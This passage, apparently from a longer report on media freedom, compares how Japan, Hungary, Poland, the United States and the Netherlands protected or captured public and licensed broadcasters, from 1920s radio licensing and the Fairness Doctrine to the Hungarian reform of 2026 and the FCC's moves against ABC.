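- **2001:** NHK managers cut a documentary about a citizens' tribunal on wartime sexual slavery, shortly after senior staff met Abe Shinzo, then deputy chief cabinet secretary. Abe denied applying pressure. A Tokyo court found in 2007 that the managers had altered the programme out of regard for politicians' remarks, though the Supreme Court later overturned its award of damages.
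- **2006:** The communications minister ordered NHK's international radio service to give particular attention to North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens.
- **2014:** Momii Katsuto became NHK's president after Abe, by then prime minister, had appointed new governors. Momii said at his first press conference that NHK could not say "left" when the government said "right". He was speaking about international broadcasting.

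The ministry licenses private stations directly. In 1993 a news executive at TV Asahi told colleagues that he had wanted coverage to help remove the LDP from government. Parliament summoned him to testify, and the ministry attached conditions to the station's new licence. In 2016 the communications minister, Takaichi Sanae, who became prime minister in 2025, told parliament that the government could order a station off the air if it repeatedly broke the rule on political fairness. No minister has ever given such an order over a programme's content, but stations have reason to be careful because they need a licence.

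Observers disagree about how independent NHK is. The Japan Times' *NHK a fount of info, a lot of it from the government* (2009) reported that NHK's fiercest critics likened it to state media in China and North Korea. That comparison is far-fetched, because NHK has private competitors and Japan has a free press. But NHK's independence is still a close call. State Media Monitor's *Japan Broadcasting Corporation (NHK)* (2026) shows that the project classed NHK as captured from 2022 to 2024, then moved it to its independent group in 2025 because it found no evidence of systematic government direction. NHK's freedom seems to rest partly on the LDP's restraint, whereas ZDF can defend its freedom in court.

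### Hungary after 2010

Being public does not by itself protect a broadcaster from capture. From the 1990s, Hungary's public broadcasters had boards of party delegates and civic group representatives. After the country stopped charging households a licence fee in 2002, the broadcasters depended on the state budget. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the media laws and the constitution without other parties' votes.

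New laws created a media authority and brought public television, radio and the news agency MTI under one central body, MTVA. Choosing the authority's Media Council required a two-thirds vote, which normally forces parties to compromise, but Fidesz had two thirds by itself. The International Press Institute's *Tisza's victory offers historic opportunity for media freedom reform in Hungary* (2026) reports that Fidesz filled all five seats and that most of the council's tenders over the past decade favoured outlets aligned with the party.

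In 2011 most independent journalists left public media or lost their jobs there, according to DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026). Private media offered them few alternatives. In 2018 business people close to Orbán gave more than 476 outlets to one foundation, and the state spent its advertising money on friendly media. IPI cites an estimate that Fidesz directly or indirectly controlled 80% of the market.

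Courts outside Hungary acted too late to prevent this. The authority refused to renew the frequency of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, which went off the air in February 2021. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule against Hungary until 2026. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) reports that the court found that refusing a licence automatically, even for minor breaches the station had since corrected, was disproportionate.

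Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation that came fully into force in August 2025, requires governments to choose the heads of public broadcasters by open and objective procedures, protect them from arbitrary dismissal, and fund the broadcasters adequately and predictably. Orbán's government asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation. *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act* (2026), by the Hungarian media research group Mérték, argues that the authority should have investigated the sale of the publisher Ringier Hungary to Indamedia under the new rules and sought the opinion of the European board that the act created. The European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary, but such proceedings move slowly, and voters removed Orbán's government before they ended.

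On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán lost despite his hold on the media, which fits the modest average effects that the radio studies found.

### Undoing capture in Hungary and Poland

Magyar's government moved fast. Its media law passed on 23 June by 145 votes to 39, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026), 11 days after ministers had submitted it and without public consultation. Sorbán (2026), in *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*, sets out what it does. The law ended the terms of the Media Council and of the public broadcaster's managers, and split MTI from radio and television. It also created two supervisory bodies:

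- **Independent Public Media Board:** nine members, three nominated by the governing party, three by the opposition and three by media professionals' organisations. It oversees finances and independence.
- **Public Service Council:** 18 members from bodies such as the Academy of Sciences, the churches and the Olympic committee. It writes a charter for public broadcasting, on the model of the BBC's, and reviews performance each year.

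This resembles the German design but lacks the backing of federal states. The professionals' three nominees, who serve five years, hold the deciding votes if the parties' nominees, who serve four, split evenly. The opposition's quota also gives the old regime a say. RTL.hu's *Másfél hónap után újra szól a Kossuth Rádió* (2026) reports that Fidesz nominated the former director of Kossuth Radio, the main public station.

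On 7 July the news channel M1 replaced its programmes with a black screen and an apology for years of lying, and public radio and television stopped broadcasting news. Orbán called the changes a step in Tisza's "tyranny". M1's news returned on 20 August. Budai heard no opposition politician's voice in the first bulletin (*Negyvennégy nap sötétség után feltámadt a köztévé, teljesen átírták az M1 Híradót*, 2026). Telex judged the same bulletin balanced and said it included opposition views, according to CEETV's *Hungarian public news back on air after media reforms* (2026). Both accounts could be right if the newsreader reported the opposition's criticism without playing a recording.

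CEETV also reports a more worrying case. The government-appointed interim managers named a head of news who had worked for companies close to Orbán's circle. Magyar and others criticised the choice, and the broadcaster reversed it the next day. Magyar may have been right about the candidate, but the reform was meant to stop the broadcaster from dropping editors after the prime minister complains.

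By November the new system was still incomplete. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) judged that the reform wrote independence into law while centralising control, and reported plans to cut up to 160 jobs. *Folytatódik a vezérigazgatói posztra pályázók meghallgatása* (Ancsy, 2026) reported that the board received 27 applications for chief executive and accepted 14 as valid. The board streamed the hearings live on 19 and 20 November and planned to choose by that weekend. Hungary had tried quotas before, and one applicant had chaired the old public television board as a party's delegate.

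*Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, warns against replacing one party's control with another's. It calls for open appointments and a wider law, and the government has promised proper consultation on that law. Magyar's majority is large enough to rewrite the new safeguards, as Orbán's was to rewrite the old ones.

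Poland shows how hard the same job is without such a majority. The Law and Justice party won office in 2015, and within months a new law let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. A National Media Council with a ruling-party majority then took over the appointments. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal found that parliament had wrongly excluded the constitutional broadcasting regulator from these appointments, but the government left the council in place. Few households paid the licence fee reliably, and the state topped it up with large grants that parliament controlled.

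Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election but could not change the law, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto any change. In December 2023 the culture minister dismissed the broadcasters' managers anyway, treating the companies as ordinary firms with the state as shareholder. After Duda vetoed their funding, the minister put them into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them. Fakti.bg quotes an observer who thinks public television now reports relatively freely and impartially again. But human rights lawyers doubted that the minister had acted legally, and judges disagreed about whether to register the changes. Two years later the companies were still formally in liquidation, so their independence depended on the government's goodwill.

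Both new governments had to remove managers before their terms ended, which Article 5 of the Media Freedom Act normally discourages. The article protects whoever holds the job, including people an earlier government appointed to spread propaganda. But relaxing that protection is dangerous. In 2024 Robert Fico's government dissolved Slovakia's public broadcaster and founded a new one, removing a director whose term had years left.

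### Which safeguards held

| | Who appoints | Money | Courts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16 states and many social groups | Household fee, set on expert advice | Ruled against the chancellor in 1961 and the states in 2014 and 2021 | No government has taken control; parties influence jobs |
| Japan | Prime minister, with parliament's consent | Household fee, but parliament approves the budget | Minor part | No takeover, but repeated pressure |
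| Hungary, 2010–26 | Fidesz alone, through its two-thirds majority | State budget | EU court acted five years late | Captured until an election |
| Poland, 2016–23 | Ruling majority | Weak fee plus state grants | Government ignored the 2016 ruling | Captured until an election |

Dividing the power of appointment protected broadcasters from capture where rival parties controlled different appointments. Germany's states have never all had the same governing party, so someone in office has always had a reason to sue. Spreading seats among social groups helped less, and requiring a large majority failed completely in Hungary because one party had that majority.

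Protected funding seems to help, but Japan shows that a household fee is not enough if politicians must approve the budget each year. Germany's fee has survived partly because the Constitutional Court enforces it, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the fee from that of the court.

Courts protected broadcasting where governments obeyed their rulings. Adenauer complied with a judgment he thought was wrong, while Poland's government did not act on a ruling against it. This difference reflects the politicians more than the legal design. Germany has never had a chancellor with a majority like Orbán's, and several of its safeguards rest on state treaties, so its record does not show that they would survive such a majority. Until December 2024, a simple majority in parliament could change the basic rules of Germany's Constitutional Court. Parliament then wrote the number of judges and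 the length of their terms into the constitution, partly because of what had happened in Hungary and Poland.

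## American licensing, spectrum scarcity and the Fairness Doctrine

West Germany and Japan tried to protect public broadcasters from politicians. The United States relied on private stations, whose owners needed licences from a federal commission that could decline to renew them. No president could take over American radio by replacing one director-general, but every station had a reason to care what the government thought of it.

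### Licences in the public interest

Before 1927 the government had almost no control over the stations it licensed. In April 1926 a court in Illinois ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover could not punish a station for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. About 200 new stations opened in the following months, and many drowned each other out.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927. It created a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant licences for up to three years if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress did not define. The Act barred the commission from censoring programmes and required any station that let one election candidate use its airtime to offer rivals the same opportunity. The Communications Act of 1934 kept these rules and passed the work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose members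 the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

The commission therefore could not censor a station, but it had to judge whether the station's programmes served the public. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, argue that this contradiction let politicians use the commission against their critics. Both worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

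The courts got around the contradiction by defining censorship narrowly. John Brinkley, who ran a station in Kansas, sold patent medicines over the air and implanted goat glands in men as a cure for infertility. When the commission refused to renew his licence, a court upheld the decision in 1931, reasoning that the commission had judged his past conduct and had not stopped any broadcast in advance.

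Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, lost his station because of that reasoning. About 600,000 people listened regularly to KGEF, where Shuler accused local officials of corruption. His attacks helped force out the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, and the district attorney, who was later convicted of taking a bribe. At the hearing on KGEF's licence, Nix questioned the witnesses as the complainant's lawyer. The commission's examiner still recommended renewal, because Shuler's talks filled only three of the station's 23 hours a week. The commission overruled its examiner, and a court upheld the decision in 1932, citing Shuler's contempt convictions and his attacks on Catholics and Jews.

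The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that Minnesota could not shut down a newspaper that accused officials of corruption, even though the paper was also viciously antisemitic. Under that ruling, Shuler could have printed in Los Angeles what he was not allowed to broadcast.

### The broadcasters' code of 1939

Radio stations also regulated themselves. In July 1939 their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, adopted a code for controversial subjects. Members were to give these subjects free airtime, with a fair balance of views, and sell such time only to election campaigns.

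Father Coughlin, whose broadcasts had cost Roosevelt votes in 1936, bought his airtime, so the rule hurt him. A few stations had already dropped him after he made excuses for Nazi attacks on Jews in November 1938. Many others let his contracts run out under the code, and he gave up his regular broadcasts in 1940. He continued his political work until the church ordered him to stop in 1942.

The code is a better example of institutional adaptation than the founding of the BBC, because the stations had already seen what Coughlin, and dictators abroad, could do with radio. But private owners adopted it, partly to head off government rules, and it also affected people with much less access to the air than Coughlin had. Some stations used it to turn away trade unions while companies went on sponsoring commentators who criticised unions. In 1945, after the car workers' union complained about an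 Ohio station, the FCC said that a blanket refusal to sell time for controversial subjects was not in the public interest.

### From Mayflower to the Fairness Doctrine

The FCC first tried to keep station owners' opinions off the air. Mayflower Broadcasting applied to take over the licence of WAAB, a Massachusetts station owned by the Yankee Network, which often criticised Roosevelt's New Deal. In January 1941 the FCC let Yankee keep the station because it had stopped broadcasting editorials, and declared that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate".

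Roosevelt was putting pressure on the FCC at the same time. Newspapers owned about a third of radio stations by 1939, and only a quarter of newspapers supported him in 1940. In December 1940 he asked the FCC's chairman, James Fly, when he would hold hearings on newspapers that owned stations. Fly held them, and no ban on newspaper ownership followed. But Samples and Matzko report that Fly left newspapers' applications for FM licences undecided for two and a half years.

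The Mayflower ruling led many owners to avoid opinion entirely. In 1949 the FCC replaced it with the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to devote reasonable time to public controversies and to air contrasting views on them. Unlike the equal-time rule, it covered issues rather than candidates, did not require equal minutes, and let stations choose who would speak for the other side. In 1967 the FCC also codified a rule that stations must offer free reply time to anyone whose character they attacked during such a discussion.

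Victor Pickard, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts the doctrine among the few victories of 1940s media reformers. They had wanted more, and in 1946 an FCC report known as the Blue Book proposed making licences depend on carrying non-profit and public affairs programmes and on limiting advertising. Broadcasters attacked it as socialistic, and the FCC hardly enforced it.

### Scarcity and its critics

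The Supreme Court relied on spectrum scarcity to allow rules for radio that it would not have allowed for newspapers. The argument is that government may regulate broadcasters because there are too few usable frequencies for everyone who wants one. The Court first relied on it in 1943, in a case about the power of networks over local stations. In 1941 the FCC had restricted the contracts that networks could make with stations and had barred NBC from running two networks. NBC sued and lost.

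Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that radio, unlike other means of expression, was not available to all, so the government had to choose who could use it. He added that the case would be quite different if the commission chose among applicants by their political views. NBC sold its second network, which became ABC.

The Court took the argument further in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A small Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack by the conservative preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book against the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply. The justices unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that nobody has a constitutional right to a licence when there are more applicants than frequencies, so the government may require whoever gets one to share it. They also held that listeners'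 right to hear a range of views came before broadcasters' rights.

The station warned that such duties would push broadcasters away from controversy. The Court agreed that this would be serious but accepted the FCC's assurance that the danger was speculative. According to Samples and Matzko, an operative of the Democratic National Committee had secretly engineered the case, and the justices didn't know that the party had been using the doctrine to drive conservative programmes off the air.

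Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers, without mentioning *Red Lion*. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his reply to its editorials against him, as a 1913 state law required. The justices unanimously struck down the law. They acknowledged that few cities still had competing newspapers but held that government could not tell editors what to print. They also thought that editors required to print replies might avoid controversy, an effect the Court had called speculative for radio.

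Ronald Coase had already rejected the scarcity argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He argued that almost every resource is scarce, including land and labour, but nobody concludes that a commission must decide who uses each one. Stations interfered with each other in the 1920s because nobody had a defined right to a frequency. If the government defined such rights and sold them, owners could trade them, and prices would determine who used each frequency. Demand for licences was so high partly because the government gave them away. Coase compared the system to a federal commission that chose who could publish newspapers in every American town.

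When Coase proposed to the FCC that it sell frequencies, one commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. The FCC has auctioned frequencies for mobile phones and other services since 1994, raising more than $200 billion, but most established television stations never paid the government for theirs.

Coase showed that scarcity does not by itself justify government control over programmes. The government also caused some of the scarcity. Samples and Matzko cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Hazlett that early decisions confined AM radio to about 5% of the frequencies it could have used. But allocating frequencies by price would give stations to whoever could pay most, and Hugenberg's newspapers and newsreels in Germany showed what a rich owner with a political cause could do. Coase's defenders can reply that antitrust law could limit each owner's holdings without the government judging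 what anyone broadcasts.

Cable and the internet have since weakened the scarcity argument. In 1997 the Supreme Court refused to extend the broadcasting rules to the internet because the internet is not limited by scarce frequencies. But the Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, so the government can still impose requirements on an ABC station that it could not impose on a newspaper or a website.

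### What the Fairness Doctrine achieved

The doctrine put some views on the air that stations would have left out. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to carry messages about the dangers of smoking. Cigarette sales per adult fell over the next three years. They rose a little after January 1971, when a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect and stations no longer had to balance it. Prices and health warnings changed in the same years, so the decline can't be attributed to the messages alone. In 1976 the FCC ordered a West Virginia station to cover strip mining, a major local controversy that the station had largely ignored. The FCC rarely enforced this duty to cover controversial issues.

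The FCC could be slow to enforce the doctrine. In Jackson, Mississippi, the television station WLBT promoted segregation and shut out supporters of civil rights. The FCC renewed its licence anyway. A church group and Black residents sued, and in 1969 a federal court took the licence away.

Politicians were often quicker to use the doctrine. President John F. Kennedy appointed a new FCC chairman in 1963 and told him, "It is important that stations be kept fair." The White House then secretly organised a committee that demanded reply time from stations whose conservative hosts attacked Kennedy's treaty banning most nuclear tests. When an Alabama station asked the committee to pay for its time, the FCC ruled that stations had to give free reply time to groups that said they could not afford to pay. During the 1964 election the Democrats used fairness complaints to obtain about 1,700 free broadcasts.

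Samples and Matzko report that the Kennedy administration's campaign as a whole, which included tax audits of conservative broadcasters, pushed hundreds of stations into dropping conservative programmes. They also claim that in the 1960s the FCC enforced the strengthened rules only against stations that aired conservatives. This claim is too broad, because the ruling on cigarette advertisements applied to every station that carried them.

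Richard Nixon's staff copied Kennedy's methods but targeted the big television networks. In October 1969 Nixon told his staff 21 times to act against coverage he considered unfair. His aide Charles Colson met the heads of the networks and reported that they were "very much afraid of us". In 1972 the White House proposed holding local stations responsible for bias in network news when they renewed their licences, but it dropped the plan after an outcry.

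*The Washington Post*, which led the reporting on the Watergate scandal, could publish without a licence, but its parent company needed licences for two television stations in Florida. Nixon's allies challenged those licences. Katharine Graham, who ran the parent company, later called the challenges the most effective threat the company faced during Watergate.

### Repeal and talk radio

In 1985 the FCC reported about 60 cases in which the Fairness Doctrine had discouraged broadcasters from covering controversial subjects. Broadcasters, who wanted the rule abolished, supplied most of the evidence. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill in June, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in August.

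The growth of informational radio after the repeal is better evidence of a chilling effect. Hazlett and David Sosa found in 1997 that the share of AM stations with news, talk or other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. The rise was much smaller on FM, which suggests that the repeal was not the only cause. AM stations had been losing music listeners to FM's better sound and needed a new product, and satellites had made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national in August 1988. AM talk would probably have grown without the repeal, but few stations would have given one host three hours a day if they had also had to air opposing views.

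The new programmes were mostly one-sided. In 2007 the Center for American Progress and Free Press, both on the left, surveyed 257 news and talk stations owned by the five largest commercial radio companies and found that 91% of their weekday political talk was conservative. Listeners could find other views on television, in newspapers and online, so no one was close to controlling the air. Supporters of the doctrine can still fairly say that without it radio carried more political talk but was no more balanced.

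### Federal money for public broadcasting

The United States started funding public broadcasting nationally only in 1967, when Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit that passed federal money to local stations. The law barred officials from directing the stations' programmes. After Nixon vetoed the Corporation's funding in 1972, partly out of anger at the stations' political coverage, Congress began approving the money two years in advance to make it harder for a hostile government to punish them quickly.

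That protection failed in July 2025, when Congress, at President Donald Trump's request, cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The votes were 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. Republicans argued that the national networks, NPR and PBS, were biased and that taxpayers need not pay for media when there were so many private alternatives. The corporation began to close within weeks, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Federal money made up a small part of NPR's income, but many rural stations depended on it.

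A legislature may end a subsidy, and doing so gives the government no control over programmes. Stations that survive on donations have one less reason to fear politicians. But a single party's majority could withdraw the advance funding as easily as an earlier majority had granted it, whereas a court protects Germany's household fee.

### The FCC in 2025 and 2026

Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Carr told a Senate committee that December that the FCC was not an independent agency. Under Carr the FCC has used four powers over broadcasters:

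| Power | What the rules require | Use since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| News distortion | Evidence that a station deliberately slanted or staged the news | Reopened a complaint about how CBS edited an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024 |
| Approving mergers | A transfer of licences must serve the public interest | Approved the sale of CBS's owner to Skydance after Skydance promised to air varied viewpoints and appoint an ombudsman |
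| Equal time | Stations must offer rival candidates comparable time, except on genuine news programmes | Warned television talk shows and investigated ABC's *The View* |
| Licence renewal | Renewal normally comes every eight years, but the FCC may call it earlier if an investigation requires it | Called in eight ABC licences at once |

Carr also made threats that did not lead to formal action. In September 2025, after the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel made on-air remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Carr said, "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel for several days. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) also describes Carr threatening the licences of stations that broadcast what he considered false coverage of the war in Iran.

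In 1959 Congress exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events from the equal-time rule. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Equal Time Rule*, Congress still had to suspend the rule in 1960 so that Kennedy and Nixon could debate on television without including every minor candidate. The rule also led many stations to avoid political programmes altogether, according to Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, a textbook chapter.

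Talk shows relied on the exemption for news interviews. In January 2026 the FCC (2026) warned that its 2006 ruling exempting interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* applied to that show alone, and said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show qualified. ABC replied that the FCC had exempted *The View* in 2002 (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*).

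There is a case for enforcing the rule. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, which found that 31 Democrats and no elected Republicans appeared on late-night shows in the second half of 2025. In Noveck (2026), *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, Carr follows the reasoning of *Red Lion* when he argues that broadcasters owe the public something in return for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars.

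But the FCC addressed its warning only to television, although talk radio leans strongly the other way politically, as TechFreedom (2026) told the agency in formal comments. Burgett, in *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows*, thinks the same interpretation would logically cover radio too, but so far Carr has pursued only television.

The largest step came on 28 April 2026, when the FCC (2026) ordered ABC to apply within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight stations it owns. The order cited an investigation into discrimination, and Carr said he was concerned about the company's diversity policies. The day before, Trump had told ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke, according to Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). ABC's New York station, WABC-TV, stated in its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* that the FCC had not demanded an early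 renewal in more than five decades.

ABC changed its programmes during the dispute. *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reported that *The View* had cut back its interviews with candidates from February. The show had none in the months before the November elections. Kimmel put his interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate from Texas, on YouTube instead of television. Talarico's planned appearance on Stephen Colbert's CBS show had already fallen through at the last minute in February. *The FCC and the “Equal Opportunities” Rule* (Skall, 2026) links this to Carr's remarks.

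In July ABC chose not to broadcast a speech by Trump on its television network. Carr then said the decision could affect ABC's licences, according to Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026). ABC's lawyers later said ABC had streamed the speech only because of political pressure.

ABC and its owner, Disney, sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review, finding that it was probably unconstitutional retaliation. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted 11 times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. The FCC argued that courts should wait until it had actually refused a renewal. She disagreed, finding that the review itself was enough to frighten an ordinary broadcaster. *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s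 Targeting of ABC* (De Guzman, 2026) quotes her as saying "This is not a close case." The FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law.

### Balance as a means of pressure

Both parties have used balance rules to pressure broadcasters, but the pressure did not depend on those rules. Roosevelt's FCC used an inquiry into newspaper ownership, Nixon's allies challenged the licences of the *Post*'s stations, and the 2026 review of ABC rested on discrimination rules, almost 39 years after the Fairness Doctrine ended. In each case, officials could refuse to renew a licence, and repealing the doctrine did not remove that power.

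A balance rule adds to this power because someone has to decide what counts as balanced, or which interviews count as news. A requirement that AI systems be politically neutral would similarly let some official decide what counts as neutral. Officials can also enforce such a rule selectively, which is harder to prove than an openly partisan order.

American licensing still gave the government much less control than Papen's interior ministry had in 1932. Carr could threaten owners but not write their programmes, and owners could go to court if they were willing. In December 2024 Disney agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump that many lawyers thought it could win. It later fought over the licences under a new chief executive, and it had far more money than the small radio stations of the 1960s.

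The court ruling took almost seven months, and the congressional elections were held during that time. The ruling is also narrow. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that AliKhan refused to bar the FCC from threatening ABC in other ways, because the network had not specified what those threats might be. The first of the eight licences comes up for ordinary renewal in 2028, when Trump will still be president.

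## Dutch broadcasting: airtime shared among social groups

From 1930 the Netherlands divided radio airtime among rival associations, each representing a different part of society, rather than building a single public broadcaster or leaving radio to private companies. Each group had its own hours, staff and programmes, whereas German broadcasting councils put churches, unions and parties on the board of one station.

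The arrangement grew out of pillarisation, the division of Dutch social life among Catholic, Protestant, socialist and liberal organisations. People often attended their own group's schools, joined its trade unions and read its newspapers. A constitutional settlement in 1917 gave religious schools equal public funding and all men the vote. Melching's *De omroepkwestie* treats pillarisation as a political strategy that only later became a habit. By working together, and sometimes with the Social Democrats, Catholics and Protestants could outvote the liberal elite.

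### Dividing the airtime

Regular Dutch broadcasts began in 1919. In the mid-1920s a general broadcaster, the HDO, dominated the Hilversum transmitter, which belonged to a subsidiary of the electronics firm Philips. The Protestant NCRV, the Catholic KRO and the socialist VARA rented hours on the transmitter. The HDO hoped to become the national broadcaster, and Philips backed it because good programmes sold radio sets.

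In September 1926 the government gave the licence for a second wavelength to the NCRV and the KRO. The minister responsible belonged to a Protestant party, and four members of the cabinet belonged to the NCRV. Philips mainly wanted settled rules quickly, so it changed sides that autumn. It lent the two religious associations a complete transmitter and took half the shares in the company that ran it. The associations contributed mainly the licence, and Melching found that they repaid only a limited part of their debt. The transmitter opened at Huizen in October 1927. An Act of 1928 required the minister to divide airtime "fairly", and by then the religious associations already had a strong claim to half of it.

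On 15 May 1930 a Catholic minister, Paul Reymer, announced the division:

| Who received the time | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AVRO, the HDO's successor | Liberal in outlook, though it claimed to serve everyone | 20% |
| VARA | Socialist | 20% |
| KRO | Catholic | 20% |
| NCRV | Protestant | 20% |
| VPRO and several small broadcasters | Liberal Protestants, freethinkers and others | 5% |
| General programme | Made jointly | 15% |

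The decree halved AVRO's airtime. According to *Reymer publiceert fel omstreden Zendtijdbesluit*, the previous minister had already received a petition with 400,000 signatures for AVRO to have its own transmitter. In September about 140,000 people demonstrated in The Hague, but the government kept the decree. The general programme hardly worked in practice.

Some associations that gained from the division had not wanted it. VARA had been willing to accept a few hours a week on a national broadcaster, but after some hesitation it supported the new system because that gave it a fifth of the airtime. The VPRO still preferred a national broadcaster. The governing parties had set the shares for their own associations as well as for rival ones.

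### Censorship, outsiders and separate audiences

Although the associations shared the airtime, the state still controlled what they said. In 1929 the minister had the first broadcast of the freethinkers' association, the VRO, cut off halfway because remarks about Mussolini supposedly endangered state security. *Zendmachtiging VRO ingetrokken* describes regular rejections of the VRO's material after the government set up a radio control commission in 1930. The government eventually withdrew the VRO's licence.

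The commission approved talks in advance, and officials could interrupt a broadcast. The Hokitika Guardian's *Radio Ban* (1933) reported that the government had banned socialist associations from broadcasting songs it considered a danger to the nation. When socialists tried anyway, a supervisor immediately cut off the station.

In January 1934 Germany executed Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutch communist convicted of setting fire to the Reichstag. VARA followed the news with a five-minute pause, and the government punished it by banning it from the air for a day. *De VARA wordt bestraft met uitzendverbod* reports that the interior minister, J.A. de Wilde, offered VARA's hours to AVRO and the NCRV. Both refused, citing sportsmanship. De Wilde told the Senate that if this continued, the state would have to do the broadcasting itself. This is the best pre-war evidence that dividing control helped,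 because the minister could ban VARA for a day but could not make its competitors take over its hours.

Groups outside the division of airtime had much less protection. A radical trade union federation founded its own broadcaster, the ROVA, in 1929, but the governing religious parties kept it off the air. After a naval mutiny in 1933, the government also tried to remove communist and fascist voices from radio. A small revolutionary socialist party responded by setting up an illegal transmitter.

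Some Catholic leaders wanted radio to keep the groups apart. Charles Ruys de Beerenbrouck, who led the Catholic party and chaired several radio commissions, warned that radio entered the home and could do great harm before anyone could stop it. In 1954 the Catholic bishops forbade their followers to listen regularly to VARA, which suggests that some Catholics were listening.

The system made it easy to hear only one's own side, but listeners could tune to both transmitters, and much of the output was not political. Terra Media's *Radio Netherlands* reports that speech ranged from 25% of airtime at AVRO to 41% at the NCRV in 1937, with music filling the rest. These figures cover what the associations broadcast, so they do not show how many people heard the other side's talks.

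### Occupation and return

Germany invaded in May 1940, and the Dutch army surrendered within days. The associations continued to broadcast at first but adapted to the occupation. AVRO, under its director Willem Vogt, dismissed Jewish staff. The municipality of Hilversum commissioned Wijfes (2025), which examines whether the dismissals were an antisemitic act.

The Dutch control commission also kept working under German occupation. *Emotionele prikkels*, a review of a book on radio censorship, dates the commission's last approval of a talk by a VARA official to January 1941. After that the Germans censored radio directly. As in Germany in 1933, a democracy's system of control stayed in use after the government that created it had lost power.

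In March 1941 the occupiers replaced all the associations with one state broadcaster, which carried Nazi propaganda. The change took ten months, whereas Hitler's ministers could use German radio from their first day in office. The division of Dutch radio may have slowed the Germans, or they may have waited because the associations were already cooperating. In May 1943 they ordered the Dutch to hand in their radio sets, largely to stop them listening to London.

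After the liberation, the associations had to fight to return. Pieter Gerbrandy, the wartime prime minister, had supported the old system, but he came back from London an admirer of the BBC. In a survey, 80% of the staff of the temporary post-war radio service wanted a national broadcaster. But the associations' leaders had stayed in secret contact during the occupation and pressed to get their rights back. Melching thinks the occupation had compromised the idea of a single national broadcaster. Its supporters gave up in 1947, when the associations resumed making their own programmes and set up a joint body to run the orchestras, choirs and technical services.

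The associations returned because their leaders and supporters outlasted the regime that had abolished them, but only after Allied armies had driven out the Germans.

### Pirates, members and newcomers

The restored system was closed to newcomers. Airtime shares stayed at their 1930 levels regardless of how many people listened, and the associations delayed the large-scale introduction of television until they could run it themselves.

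Competitors got around the rules by broadcasting from the sea. Radio Veronica began sending pop music and advertisements from a ship in 1960. In 1964 the company REM started a commercial television station on a platform off the Dutch coast, and the government raided it that December. In February 1965 the cabinet fell because its parties could not agree on commercial broadcasting.

The Broadcasting Act of 1967 let new associations apply for a licence and tied airtime to membership. Associations with 100,000, 250,000 and at least 400,000 members received airtime in a ratio of 1:3:5. Subscribers to an association's programme guide counted as members, so membership reflected demand for television listings as well as loyalty to a cause.

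This benefited associations that belonged to no pillar. TROS, which grew out of the REM venture, attracted members with light entertainment, and Veronica entered the public system in the 1970s. Critics coined the word *vertrossing* for the spread of TROS's style to its competitors. Melching calls the Act a Pyrrhic victory for the old associations, because opening the system to popular newcomers helped break up the pillars. In 1989 commercial television began reaching Dutch viewers from Luxembourg. In 2014 the Catholic KRO merged with the Protestant NCRV, AVRO with TROS, and VARA with the youth broadcaster BNN.

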